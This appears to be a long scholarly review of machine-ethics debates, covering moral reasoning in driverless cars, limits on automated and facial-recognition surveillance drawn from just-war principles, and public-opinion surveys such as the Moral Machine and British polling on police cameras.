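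In Poulsen and colleagues' paper, Winfield notes that nobody knows whether moral reasoning increases trust, because nobody has run a proper field trial. He predicts that people will trust a robot that explains its actions and behaves as they expect. A trial could compare two fleets of cars that differed only in whether their software reasoned morally. If cyclists trusted the reasoning cars more, the result would confirm the prediction but would not show that the cars deserved that trust.

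The argument from misuse is that a moral machine could refuse to help someone do wrong. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a woman who has been drinking at home when her partner attacks her. She runs to her car, but a breathalyser detects the alcohol and the engine will not start. They think the example shows how unclear the right action can be, and how easily a machine that enforces morality could override a person's judgement. Formosa and Ryan reply that an ordinary breathalyser lock is no better, since it cannot even take her danger into account.

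But moral reasoning would help her only if the car knew about the attack, and for that it would have to watch or listen to its owner. An emergency override that also alerted the police would help her without moral reasoning or surveillance. Whether to fit the lock at all depends on a value judgement about how far a machine may overrule its user. Data on drink-driving deaths and failed escapes would inform that judgement but not settle it.

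Moral software can also be misused. Winfield reports that he and a colleague turned an ethical robot into an aggressive one by changing less than a line of code. Anyone can tamper with ordinary driving software too, but he thinks it is unusually dangerous to keep rules about whom to protect in one place.

### Better judgement and better theories

Some advocates hope that machines will judge better than people, because machines do not get tired or favour their friends. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that consistency is good only if the machine is consistently right, and philosophers do not agree on how anyone could know that. They add that emotions may be necessary for moral judgement, and that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them.

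Formosa and Ryan answer with the example of a car that must either swerve into a tree, killing its occupant, or carry on and kill a child. A human driver would act on instinct, while a computer might have time to weigh what is at stake. They say that this requires only a value judgement, not a theory of moral truth. The judgement is that it is better to consider the moral issues before a life-or-death decision than not to.

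That may be so, but Formosa and Ryan compare the reasoning car with a panicking human, when they should compare it with a car that follows a rule. That car also acts on moral considerations, which its engineers could weigh at leisure with advice from cyclists, doctors and lawyers. The reasoning car would do better only if it noticed something important that the engineers had missed. Winfield thinks his experiments with a simple ethical robot refute the idea that robots resolve dilemmas better than people do. One simple robot is too little evidence for that conclusion, but Formosa and Ryan offer no measurements to show that robots have better judgement.

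The worry about lost skills is no reason to prefer either kind of car. A passenger who no longer drives will lose the habit of judging how much room to give a cyclist, whether the software reasons about the gap or only measures it.

One reason given for building moral machines is that doing so could teach us about morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that programming an ethical theory will teach us little about human morality, because such theories have little to do with how people reason. Formosa and Ryan offer the Andersons' medical advice program as a counterexample. The Andersons say it extracted from experts' judgements a principle that nobody had stated before. Other ethicists can check whether the principle is new and whether they accept it, so this reason is the easiest of the seven to test. Even if the claim is true, it supports laboratory experiments but not selling the result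 in a car.

### The proposed moratorium

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude that policy makers should suspend the sale of robots "claiming to have ethical reasoning skills" while academics study the issues. Winfield, in Poulsen and colleagues, agrees that such machines are not inevitable but calls the proposal premature, because in 2019 the only robots with explicit moral reasoning were a few laboratory prototypes. Nobody had begun to develop one for sale, and his objection holds only until somebody does.

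A more lasting objection is that a ban needs evidence of harm that milder measures could not prevent, while the lack of a good reason to build a product only gives people a reason not to buy it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins mention harms, including deception and the loss of moral skill, but a regulator could deal with deception by forbidding companies to advertise a robot as moral. In any case, their wording would let a carmaker sell exactly the same software if it stopped calling it moral. Their breathalyser example also weakens the case for a special ban, because a lock that cannot reason puts the woman in the same danger, and they do not propose to ban such locks.

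### Acceptable conduct without simulated moral reasoning

In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) think that van Wynsberghe and Robbins were right to criticise the case for artificial moral agents. They argue that machines cannot make moral decisions, because a computer manipulates symbols and numbers without understanding what they mean. But they do not think that ordinary product safety is enough. They imagine a coffee machine that gives free cups to young men and never to old women. The machine has no concept of age or sex, yet anyone watching would see discrimination, and its makers ought to prevent it. Evans and colleagues likewise want cars to behave in ways that people find acceptable, using software that does not imitate human moral thought.

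They assume that everyone near the car has a claim on its behaviour, and that the claim is stronger the more badly that person could be hurt. Designers then add a weight, called a valence, for other features that society considers relevant, such as the type of road user. A rule called a profile resolves conflicts between claims. In ordinary driving, the weights are part of the score for each path, so the car slows down or keeps its distance near someone with a strong claim. This is much like raising the weight b in our formula for passing a cyclist.

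If every available action leads to a collision, the software stops considering delay and compares only expected harm. It estimates the severity of each injury as

harm = vulnerability × change in the person's speed

where vulnerability is a constant for each type of road user. Under the profile based on John Rawls's theory of justice, the car must also keep to the traffic code and must not endanger bystanders, for example by driving on the pavement.

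Suppose a cyclist falls in front of a car with two passengers. The car can brake in its lane and hit her at 20 kilometres an hour, or swerve into an empty parked lorry, which is nearer, so the car would hit it at 40. We leave out the option of mounting the pavement, because a man is standing there. Let vulnerability be 3 for the cyclist and 1 for each passenger, and let each collision be certain if the car chooses it.

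| | Brake in lane | Swerve into lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the cyclist | 3 × 20 = 60 | 0 |
| Harm to each passenger | about 0 | 1 × 40 = 40 |
| Total harm | 60 | 80 |
| Largest harm to one person | 60 | 40 |

The utilitarian profile minimises total harm, so the car brakes and hits the cyclist. The Rawlsian profile minimises the largest harm to any one person, so the car swerves, provided that 40 is below the level at which serious injury becomes likely. If designers gave the cyclist a valence of 1.5, the weighted total for braking would rise to 90, and the utilitarian car would swerve too.

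So the software can produce a definite action in a hard case without understanding anything about cyclists, and people can inspect and change the numbers behind it. But it cannot determine which profile people should choose, and Evans and colleagues admit that selecting and justifying a profile is harder than programming one. They would base valences partly on studies of what the public finds acceptable. That is a disputable value premise, because the public may favour some people for bad reasons. They warn against treating valences as a measure of popularity, yet they list age and gender among the possible criteria. They also lack the detailed crash data needed to set the level for serious injury, which are mostly privately held.

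Formosa and Ryan would presumably call this car a simple artificial moral agent, as they do the car that counts pedestrians. Evans and colleagues deny that this car is one. Much of that disagreement is about the name. The car meets the reasoning claim if its software only has to store weights for people's claims and compare them on the spot, but not if the software must also work out for itself which features of a situation matter. None of the seven reasons shows that a car has to do the latter.

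The ability to reason morally might be useful in a harder version of the case, where the cyclist fell because the car had passed her too closely. Many people would now say that the passengers should bear more of the risk, but software that doesn't take responsibility into account would make the same choice as before. Engineers could add responsibility once they had thought of it, and Evans and colleagues expect people to keep revising the profiles. The case for a car that reasons therefore depends on how often traffic produces a morally important feature that nobody has listed, and on whether such a car would handle it better than a simpler one making an emergency stop. Both are factual questions, but there is little evidence on either. Reiter and colleagues note that developers generally test their prototypes in controlled settings, where unexpected dilemmas do not arise.

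## Arguments for moral limits on automated surveillance

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins wanted people to limit where they use dangerous machines. This is difficult with a car on an open road but much easier with a surveillance camera, because its operator can point it elsewhere or switch it off. Philosophers of surveillance have therefore mostly asked how much of the watching people should leave to software, and when anyone should be watching at all. They have paid less attention to whether the software should reason morally.

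### Manual, automatic and mixed surveillance

In *Unblinking Eyes*, the philosopher Kevin Macnish (2012) compares three ways of running closed-circuit television. In manual surveillance, an operator chooses whom to watch and decides how to respond. In full automation, a computer does both. In partial automation, the computer picks out what looks suspicious and an operator decides how to respond. Macnish considers how much information each can process, how far prejudice affects whom it picks out, and how many mistakes it makes. He treats these as moral questions because surveillance that invades people's privacy without achieving its purpose is unjustified.

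People are bad at watching many screens at once. In 2007, Glasgow had eight operators for 420 monitors. Operators get bored, and one who is absorbed in a detail may miss something odd elsewhere in the same picture. They have to choose whom to follow, and they often choose by stereotype. Clive Norris and Gary Armstrong observed 25 British operators for 592 hours in 1995 and 1996. Teenagers made up less than 15 per cent of the British population but 39 per cent of the people the operators singled out, and 65 per cent of those singled out for no obvious reason. Yet teenagers accounted for only 18 per cent of the resulting arrests. That last figure is weak because only 12 incidents led to an arrest, and Macnish warns that the whole study is old and covers only three sites.

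He uses imaginary cities to show what is wrong with watching only one group. In one city, all 2,000 teenagers shoplift, but so do 3,000 other people. Operators who watch only teenagers suspect nobody wrongly, but they miss most of the thieves. In another city, only teenagers shoplift, but 900 of the 2,000 are innocent, so the operators miss no thieves but wrongly suspect 900 people. In real cities, only some teenagers steal, and so do some adults, so profiling has both faults. It also seems to confirm itself, because operators who watch teenagers more closely will catch more teenagers.

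A computer does not get bored, but it can only recognise what its code allows. Software that raises an alarm whenever someone bends down beside a car for a while will flag people tying a shoelace or stroking a dog as well as thieves. Software can also be biased. Macnish discusses software that judges whether a bag is unattended by using people's movements to work out who is travelling together. Walking speeds and ideas of personal space differ between cultures. The average pedestrian covers 65 metres a minute in Riyadh and 84 in Canada. Software based on Western crowds might not recognise that two foreign travellers are together, so it might report a bag that one has left with the other. Macnish raises this as a possibility and has no test in which it happened. Many newer systems learn from labelled examples, but Robbins (2021) notes in *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism* that the labels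 can reinforce past biases.

A flaw in surveillance software affects everyone the system watches, while an operator's prejudice affects only the people on his own screens. But programmers can correct the software everywhere at once, which nobody can do with a hundred operators.

Macnish prefers partial automation because it combines a computer's constant monitoring with a person's common sense. Human review also keeps most of the computer's mistakes from doing much harm. If the system flags a man beside a car and the operator sees that he is tying his shoelace, the man loses almost nothing. Mistakes do more harm once staff start questioning people. Macnish cites SPOT, an American programme in which airport officers looked for signs of stress or deception. Between 2004 and 2008 they observed an estimated two billion passengers, interviewed 14,104 and arrested 1,083, none of them for terrorism.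 For every person they arrested, they interviewed about 12 others whom they did not arrest.

In partially automated surveillance, an "unblinkered" operator can still look at any screen, while a "blinkered" one sees only what the computer has flagged. In 2012 Macnish thought the unblinkered version was usually better because computers still missed so much, but he expected the blinkered version to become preferable as computers improved.

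### Whether the reviewer corrects the software

This preference depends on operators catching the computer's mistakes. Macnish admits that an operator might share the software's bias and not notice it, or might trust the software so much that he approves every alert. He suggests training and supervision, and sometimes letting the software make more mistakes, since an operator who knows that 60 per cent of alerts are wrong has a reason to check each one. His suggestion about mistakes is plausible, but he has no experiment to support it.

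We can use the National Physical Laboratory's figures to work out what his suggestion would mean for face matching. Suppose ten wanted people are among 38,000 passers-by, and the software checks faces against a watchlist of 18,000 pictures. At a threshold of 45, it would send about nine correct alerts and 46 false ones, so an officer would soon learn to expect mistakes. At 60, it would send about nine correct alerts and two false ones, so she would learn to expect it to be right. The two false matches would also be harder to spot, because only people who look very similar to someone on the list would score that high.

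The officer probably would defer more to alerts at the stricter threshold. But even if she approved every alert at a threshold of 60, she would stop only two innocent people. To do as well at 45, she would have to reject 44 of the 46 false alerts. When a mistake means that police stop someone in the street, it is unwise to rely on a careful reviewer to make up for a loose threshold.

A reviewer can also correct more errors when she has information that the software lacks. The operator watching the man beside the car can see the shoelace. An officer comparing two pictures of a face has much the same information as the software, unless she notices something else about the man, such as his height. Her checking does not necessarily make the results fairer, either. If the software wrongly flags 50 Black women and five white men, and officers reject four out of five of these alerts in each group,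 they will still stop ten Black women and one white man. An officer who sees only the software's alerts also can do nothing about a wanted person whom it missed.

Researchers could measure how much officers defer to the system's alerts by mixing known false alerts with real ones and counting how many of the false ones they reject. Counting wrongful stops would not be enough, because it leaves out the false alerts that officers caught.

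### Just war principles and a camera van

Even a careful officer with good software needs a reason to watch the street. Macnish (2014), in *Just Surveillance*, looks for a test in the just war tradition, a philosophical debate about when a state may go to war and how it may fight. He thinks similar questions apply because surveillance and war both do harm that a good enough reason may outweigh, though he does not think the two are much alike. He adapts seven principles for the decision to watch and two for the methods, and argues that surveillance is justified if it satisfies all nine.

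Suppose that after a series of knifepoint robberies, the police park a van with live facial recognition in a shopping street for one Saturday. They want to find 20 suspects, but they load their usual watchlist of 18,000 people.

| Principle | What it asks | The van |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause | Is there a good reason to watch? | The robberies are a reason to look for the 20 suspects. The police need other reasons to look for the other 17,980 people. |
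| Correct intention | Is that the real reason? | Not if the police mainly want to try out the van. |
| Proper authority | Is this a suitable body to do it? | Probably, if the police serve a legitimate government. |
| Last resort | Would less harmful methods fail? | Not if officers know the suspects' addresses and have never called there. |
| Declaration | Have the watchers announced it? | Yes, if signs stand where people can still choose another street. |
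| Chance of success | Is it likely to work? | Only if the suspects are likely to walk past. |
| Proportionality of the decision | Is the expected harm in proportion to the cause? | Perhaps for armed robbery, but probably not for unpaid fines. |
| Proportionality of the methods | Are the methods no more intrusive than the case warrants? | Deleting unmatched faces at once is easier to defend than keeping them for a month. |
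| Discrimination | Do the watchers spare innocent people as far as possible? | The van scans everyone. |

The chance of finding a suspect depends on much more than the software's accuracy. If each suspect has a 1 in 50 chance of visiting the street that Saturday, the police can expect 0.4 suspects to walk past. With software that recognises 90 per cent of them, the van would find about one suspect every three Saturdays. If 38,000 people pass each day, it would scan more than 100,000 faces in that time. Perfect software would hardly improve on this, but choosing a better time and place might.

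The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics*, also by Macnish, borrows two tests for last resort from the philosopher John Lango. Surveillance is necessary if there is no feasible alternative, or if the alternatives are worse. The van might pass the second test if the police would otherwise search every young man in the street, but not if they would otherwise knock on 20 doors.

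Discrimination is the hardest principle to satisfy. Macnish says that watching a person without any prior evidence of guilt clearly breaches it, even if the person turns out to be guilty. The police have evidence against almost none of the shoppers, so on this reading the principle forbids the van. It would also forbid ordinary street cameras, yet Macnish thinks cameras can be a proportionate response where car theft is common. He also says that watchers should discriminate as much as possible, and this weaker version would allow the van if the police shortened the list and immediately discarded everyone else's facial data.

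The choice between these readings depends on a value premise that the nine principles do not supply. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that defenders of indiscriminate cameras usually appeal to the overall benefit, while defenders of a phone tap can point to something the suspect has done. Someone who believes that innocent people have a right not to be watched may reject the van no matter how many robbers it catches.

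The theologian and surveillance scholar Eric Stoddart worried that the theory might lead to more surveillance. Macnish (2014) replies in *Response* that the kind of surveillance that spreads is what matters. He adds that surveillance should stop once it has achieved its end. For example, if the police catch the robbers by noon, they should remove the van or find a new justification for leaving it there.

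### How the argument differs from the one about cars

Shoppers have not agreed to the van, and cyclists have not agreed to share the road with driverless cars, so the lack of consent does not by itself separate the two cases. It matters more that the car could do its job just as well if the cyclist had stayed at home, while the van works only by measuring the faces of people who walk past. Macnish counts all surveillance without consent as harmful to some degree, though a good enough reason can outweigh the harm. Someone who needs the only pharmacy in the street does not consent to police surveillance by walking past the signs.

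Much of the harm from surveillance is not physical. A woman might stay away from a lawful protest because she fears that the police will record her, an example of a "chilling effect". The people who run a system may also extend it to new purposes, which is called "function creep". Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 for security, national service and rationing, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that by 1950, 39 government agencies were using them. Engineers can at least try to multiply the harm of a collision by its probability, but that is hard to do for these harms. A camera may deter the protester even when it is switched off, and the danger of a stored record of her face depends on what a later government wants to do with it.

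Better perception and prediction nearly always make a car safer for the people around it, but greater accuracy can make surveillance worse. If the police park the van beside a lawful demonstration with a watchlist of the government's critics, they wrong more people when the software misses fewer of those critics. Even where the police have a good reason to watch, a company may have achieved the software's accuracy by questionable means. Robbins gives the example of Clearview AI, which trained its face matching on billions of images copied from the internet.

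### The case for letting software watch

Many people would still rather be watched by software than by a stranger. Macnish imagines Jessica, who walks into a shop selling lingerie and adult toys without knowing that the man operating the street camera is her former boyfriend. Software looking for thieves would not flag her, and an operator who saw only what the software flagged would probably never see her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, where possible, software should also conceal everyone's identity by default and reveal it only on request.

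Automated surveillance may also treat people more equally. Macnish quotes the philosopher Emrys Westacott, who points out that a driver's race, sex or manner may influence a police officer who stops her for speeding, but they don't affect a speed camera. This is a good argument against the kind of watching Norris and Armstrong observed. But it works best for speeding, which has an exact definition. Suspicious behaviour has no such definition, and a face matcher may make more mistakes with some groups than with others. Automation removes leniency along with prejudice. A guard might let a homeless man without a ticket into a station to get warm, but an automatic gate would keep him out.

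The argument about privacy is stronger, though it leaves out how many more people software can check. Norris and Armstrong's operators singled out about 12 people in an eight-hour shift, while the van might scan 38,000 in a day, roughly 3,000 times as many. It is worse to have a bored operator follow you down the street than to have software compare your face with a list and forget it, and perhaps it is 3,000 times worse if the police really do delete the faces at once. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines surveillance as close and sustained attention to a person, and by that definition the police would hardly be watching most of the shoppers. If they keep the faces, they could later trace where any of those shoppers went, which no operator in 1995 could have done from memory. So the case for automation depends heavily on what the police store.

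### What moral behaviour would mean for a camera

Robbins concludes that, to keep meaningful control over machine learning in counter-terrorism, people should not delegate value judgements to it, or any output that requires an explanation. Labelling someone a terrorist requires an explanation because the label may stop them from flying. Saying that the software has usually been right would not be enough, just as it would not be enough if an intelligence analyst had chosen the label.

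Robbins rejects the reply that software could be made to give reasons for its labels. He argues that people can check those reasons only if they already know what would justify the label, and in that case they do not need the software. The last step does not seem to follow, because an officer who knows how to tell whether two pictures show the same man may still be unable to compare 38,000 faces with 18,000 pictures. We can still accept his limit on value judgements without that step. Under that limit, software could report that a face resembles a certain picture, which an officer can check, but not that a man deserves suspicion.

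*An Evaluation Schema for the Ethical Use of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2017) offers criteria for choosing particular machines, written for the Swiss defence ministry's technology centre. Evaluators rate a security robot green, amber or red on each criterion. Buyers can still choose a robot with a red rating, but they then have more to justify. The scheme would cover a patrol robot but might not cover a parked van with the same cameras, though many of the criteria make sense for both.

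One of Christen and colleagues' criteria conflicts with Macnish's long-term preference for a blinkered operator. They give a red rating when the machine chooses the targets and a person can only veto them, which is very nearly that operator's position. Macnish restricts what the operator sees to protect people like Jessica, while Christen and colleagues worry that such an operator has little real influence. For the van, a reasonable compromise would be to let the officer see the scene around a flagged person but not browse the rest of the crowd. The van should also meet Christen and colleagues' criterion on bias. They apply it only to robots built to cause harm, which is odd because they mention policing and surveillance as activities where bias matters.

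These proposals suggest fairly specific standards for the van:

- It should flag only people whom the police have listed for the stated purpose, at a threshold that does not leave one group with far more mistaken alerts than another. It should not flag people for looking suspicious.
- It should store nothing about people who do not match. It should keep a secure record of each alert and of what the officer did, so that investigators can later establish who was responsible for a mistake.
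- It should call a person before anyone approaches a passer-by. That person needs enough time and information to disagree with the software, and the power to overrule it.
- It should not watch when a less harmful method would do, when it has served its purpose, or where its presence would keep people away from a lawful protest.

Some of these standards may also be legal duties, but the moral argument for them does not depend on any statute. The argument supports the behaviour claim as well as the impact claim, because the van at the demonstration works as its designers intended and still wrongs the people it recognises. The last standard, though, applies mainly to the police, who must decide whether to bring the van at all, however well its software behaves.

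None of this supports the reasoning claim, and Robbins argues directly against it. The police could program the van to alert an officer whenever a crowd gathers and let her decide whether to turn off the cameras, since a camera system, unlike a car about to crash, can usually wait for an answer. This is a response to advocates of artificial moral agents, who could argue that a machine that understood why protests matter might switch itself off as soon as one began.

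## Surveys of what people accept

Macnish and Robbins derived limits on surveillance from moral principles. An engineer setting the weights in a cost formula, or a police force choosing a threshold, could instead ask the public. Researchers have surveyed people about cars on a very large scale, and the British authorities have surveyed them about police cameras. A well-run survey establishes a fact about what people say they want, but it is less clear that what people want can serve as the value premise.

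### Approving of a car and wanting to ride in it

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys of Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first, 182 people considered a car that must either kill ten pedestrians or sacrifice its only passenger, and 76 per cent thought the sacrifice more moral. In the second, with 451 people, the number of pedestrians varied. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, average approval fell to 23 per cent.

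People were less willing to buy a car that would sacrifice them than one that would protect them. In the third survey, 259 people rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, on a scale up to 100. When they imagined riding with a family member, the median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to minimise deaths. They still rated the sacrifice as moral. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people want everyone else to ride in cars that minimise deaths but are tempted to ride in one that protects them.

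A law could remove the temptation, but the respondents disliked that idea too. Among 393 people in the last survey, the median likelihood of buying was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a law requiring sacrifice might cause more deaths overall by putting people off safer cars. In the city where automated cars would cut road deaths from 100 a year to 60, 40 more people would die if the law delayed the cars by a year. If the law then saved one extra life a year, it would take 40 years to make up for those deaths. The warning is plausible if such dilemmas are rare, but it also assumes that people's ratings predict what they will buy. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that the gap may not last. It may also matter less for robotaxis, because passengers do not choose the software, though they can choose another company.

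Anyone who wants to program cars according to public opinion has to decide which of these answers to use. The moral rating seems the better choice, since we don't usually conclude that a man thinks a tax is unjust just because he is reluctant to pay it. A carmaker worried about sales would use the other answer.

### The Moral Machine

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, put similar dilemmas on a website and collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In one dilemma, a driverless car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it will kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, and if it swerves, it will kill the man, woman and boy inside. Users click on the outcome they prefer, and each session has 13 such choices.

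The dilemmas varied nine things: whether the victims were people or pets, how many there were, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were crossing legally, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. To separate these influences, the researchers used conjoint analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much each feature affects a choice when several vary at once. For age, they calculated

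effect = probability of sparing the young − probability of sparing the old

and got 0.49. Every dilemma about age spares one group and kills the other, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and users must have spared the younger group in roughly three choices out of four. The three strongest preferences were for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, but less strongly.

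Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one includes Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in countries with a stronger rule of law were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally.

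The users chose to visit the site, so they may differ from their neighbours in age, education or enthusiasm for technology. Collecting millions of answers reduces random error but doesn't correct this bias. Awad and colleagues reply that their clusters match cultural groupings that other researchers had already found. That is some evidence that the differences between countries are real, but the same pattern could appear even if every country's visitors were unusual in the same way. A better reply is that, among the 492,921 users who gave details about themselves, men and women, old and young, and religious and less religious users all leaned in the same direction on each of the nine factors. A more balanced sample would therefore probably have made a preference stronger or weaker without reversing it, unless people who never visit such sites think quite differently.

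### When people may choose equal treatment

Users of the Moral Machine could not say that a feature should be ignored. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this mattered, using British and American samples that roughly matched each country's population. Of the 1,129 people given the usual two options, 87.7 per cent chose to save women rather than men. Of another 1,223 people who could also choose to treat both groups equally, 97.9 per cent did so on the question about sex. Equal treatment was the most popular answer on every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

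This result also bears on the reasoning claim. Bigman and Gray note that a car can treat men and women equally if its software does not detect anyone's sex. So the conduct their respondents favour may require a machine to know less about people, and hardly requires it to reason about them. They also cite research in which people preferred that machines not make important ethical decisions.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray, object to the wording. The first two options mentioned killing somebody, while the third referred only to treating lives equally. One could describe the same policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording in a second study of 843 Americans, in which the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Awad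 and colleagues point out that support for equality then fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. It remained high for sex (92.6 per cent) and social status (84.7 per cent), but 53.1 per cent now wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

The reply also uses data from sliders that Moral Machine users could adjust after their 13 choices. There was one slider for each factor, and the midpoint meant equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the most common setting was equality for sex and fitness, but not for age or for obeying the law. On social status, users' choices had favoured sparing high-status people, but on the slider they mostly chose equality. Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, and people often leave a setting close to where they find it. That would exaggerate the agreement between the two methods,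 but it makes the reversal on social status more convincing.

"Equal treatment" is also ambiguous. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality, which requires only that personal characteristics not influence the decision. A car could meet this requirement by choosing at random, by alternating between the two kinds of victim from one accident to the next, or by always staying in its lane. Only the random choice gives both people in a particular accident the same chance of survival.

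They offered 102 people one of these rules at a time, alongside the options of killing one person or the other. Respondents chose the impartial option 76 per cent of the time when it meant staying on course, 67 per cent when it meant a random choice and 61 per cent when it meant alternating. The sample is small, but the result for age is striking when we set it beside the earlier ones:

| Study | Alternative to choosing by age | Result |
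|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | None | Young spared in about 75% of choices |
| Bigman and Gray, first study | "Treat equally" | 77% chose it |
| Bigman and Gray, second study | Decide who dies without considering personal features | 61% chose it |
| Paulo and colleagues | Stay on course, choose at random or alternate | 41% chose it; 59% saved the young |

Fewer people chose equal treatment when the question described more plainly what it would involve. The samples differ, so wording may not explain all of the change. But one survey could be cited as evidence that the public favours equality between young and old, and another as evidence that it does not. The answers on sex are much more stable, since even in Paulo and colleagues' study about 90 per cent wanted the car to ignore it.

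### Certain deaths and ordinary risks

In all of these surveys, somebody is certain to die and the car can identify exactly who is in front of it. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic but say they needed them to keep the project manageable. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) had people drive in virtual reality towards groups of human figures of different ages and sizes. Most drivers spared as many figures as they could, and the other features had little influence. This agrees with the Moral Machine's finding that people prefer to save more lives, but gives much less support to its finding that they strongly prefer to save the young. The experiment also measured what people do at the wheel, which may differ from what they would want an engineer to program after months of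 thought.

An engineer setting the weights for overtaking a cyclist needs answers about small risks, which people may find harder to give. Suppose a survey asked how long a car should wait behind a cyclist to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of killing her, and most people said no more than ten seconds. Over a million such occasions, people would wait ten million seconds, or about 116 days, to prevent one death. The respondents would in effect have said that a cyclist's life is worth no more than four months of other people's waiting. Many who had thought ten seconds reasonable would want to change their answer after seeing this calculation. A survey about risk would therefore have to show people what their answers imply, and answering it would take more effort than clicking on a picture.

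### What the British public says about police cameras

Surveys about facial recognition concern a technology that the police already use. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), commissioned a study from the research agency Revealing Reality. The study began with focus groups between December 2024 and February 2025, including separate groups of Muslim women, people with experience of the criminal justice system and people with little access to digital technology. An online survey of 3,216 adults followed in February 2025. The researchers recruited extra respondents from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and weighted the answers to match the British population.

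Overall, 63 per cent were comfortable with the police using facial recognition. The figure depended on the purpose:

| Use | Comfortable |
|---|---|
| Searching stored images for a missing person | 78% |
| Searching stored images for a suspect | 77% |
| Live cameras looking for suspects at a large event | 72% |
| Live cameras monitoring a protest | 63% |
| An officer checking someone's face with a mobile device | 61% |

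People trusted the mobile device least because it leaves so much to one officer, and some in the focus groups worried about "bad apples". Asked about priorities for regulation, 53 per cent of survey respondents chose accuracy, 35 per cent police training and 33 per cent freedom from bias. Most respondents (81 per cent) said officers should review every match by hand. Many people also wanted clear rules on how long the police keep images, and the focus groups were particularly uneasy about images of people who match nobody. People were less demanding about openness, and 61 per cent would accept not always being told when the cameras were running if this made the public safer.

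*Facial recognition in policing*, an August 2026 statement from the ICO, describes this support as conditional on the technology being accurate, unbiased, respectful of privacy and of clear benefit to society. These conditions are sensible, but a police force can't work out what to do from them. One focus group participant wanted the software to be "like 100% accurate", which is impossible at any threshold. A loose setting misses fewer wanted people and a strict one sends fewer false alerts, so either could be called accurate. To use public opinion in choosing a setting, researchers would have to show people figures like the National Physical Laboratory's and ask them which setting they would choose.

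Other surveys found similar support. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, surveyed 3,920 adults in England and Wales for *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology*. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, 64 per cent were in favour and 11 per cent against, and independent researchers had similar results. In The Conversation's *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate*, researchers report a survey, still awaiting peer review, in which only about 10 per cent of people felt confident that they knew a lot about how the police use the technology. This matters because, in the ICO's study, people were more likely to be comfortable with it if they believed it was accurate, and that belief could be wrong.

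In December 2025 the government also opened a public consultation on a planned law. Campaigners at Big Brother Watch say the public used it to warn about a surveillance state. This need not contradict the 64 per cent support, because people choose whether to answer a consultation, much as they chose to visit the Moral Machine, and those with strong objections have more reason to do so. The surveys are therefore better evidence of how many people object, though the consultation is good evidence of what they object to.

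The government published a further report in November 2026, which it called a public dialogue. According to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, the 47-page report documents the results of the consultation. But the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) lists the dialogue separately, as targeted engagement with under-represented groups. If the Home Office's description is right, the dialogue cannot measure national support, because the organisers sought out particular groups. It would be useful for showing concerns that a national average hides, including those of people whom the software may be more likely to misidentify. From all this evidence, the Home Office concludes that the public supports a specific law but disagrees about what it should contain.

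### Whether opinion can supply the value premise

Someone who wants to justify a rule by a survey needs an argument like this:

1. Most people want the machine to follow rule X.
2. A machine ought to follow the rule that most people want.
3. Therefore the machine ought to follow rule X.

The survey supports only the first premise. The second is a value premise, and another survey cannot establish it, because the results would be relevant only if we already accepted that people's opinions settle questions of value.

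The second premise is also too strong as it stands. Awad and colleagues found that people in countries with greater economic inequality more strongly preferred to save high-status victims. It would be odd to conclude that cars in those countries ought to protect the rich. Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the Moral Machine that makes users choose between Black and white pedestrians. The results might well reveal a racial bias, but that would be no reason to build it into a car. The figure on protests raises the same problem less obviously. A majority of 63 per cent is comfortable with live cameras at protests, but most of them may never go to one. The people who would stay at home because of the cameras could be a small minority, and they would not be protected if the right to protest depended on the majority's comfort.

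Defenders of the surveys reply on democratic grounds that everyone shares the roads and pays for the police, and that neither engineers nor philosophers have any special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. Awad and colleagues argue that these decisions "cannot be left solely to either the engineers or the ethicists". They add that the ethicists' work would be useless if the public rejected the result and refused to use the cars. The point about refusal is practical, like Goodall's remark about trust, and doesn't show that the public is right. The point about authority is better, because if a company imposes a risk on a whole city, its residents have a claim to be consulted, even if an expert would have chosen the same rule.

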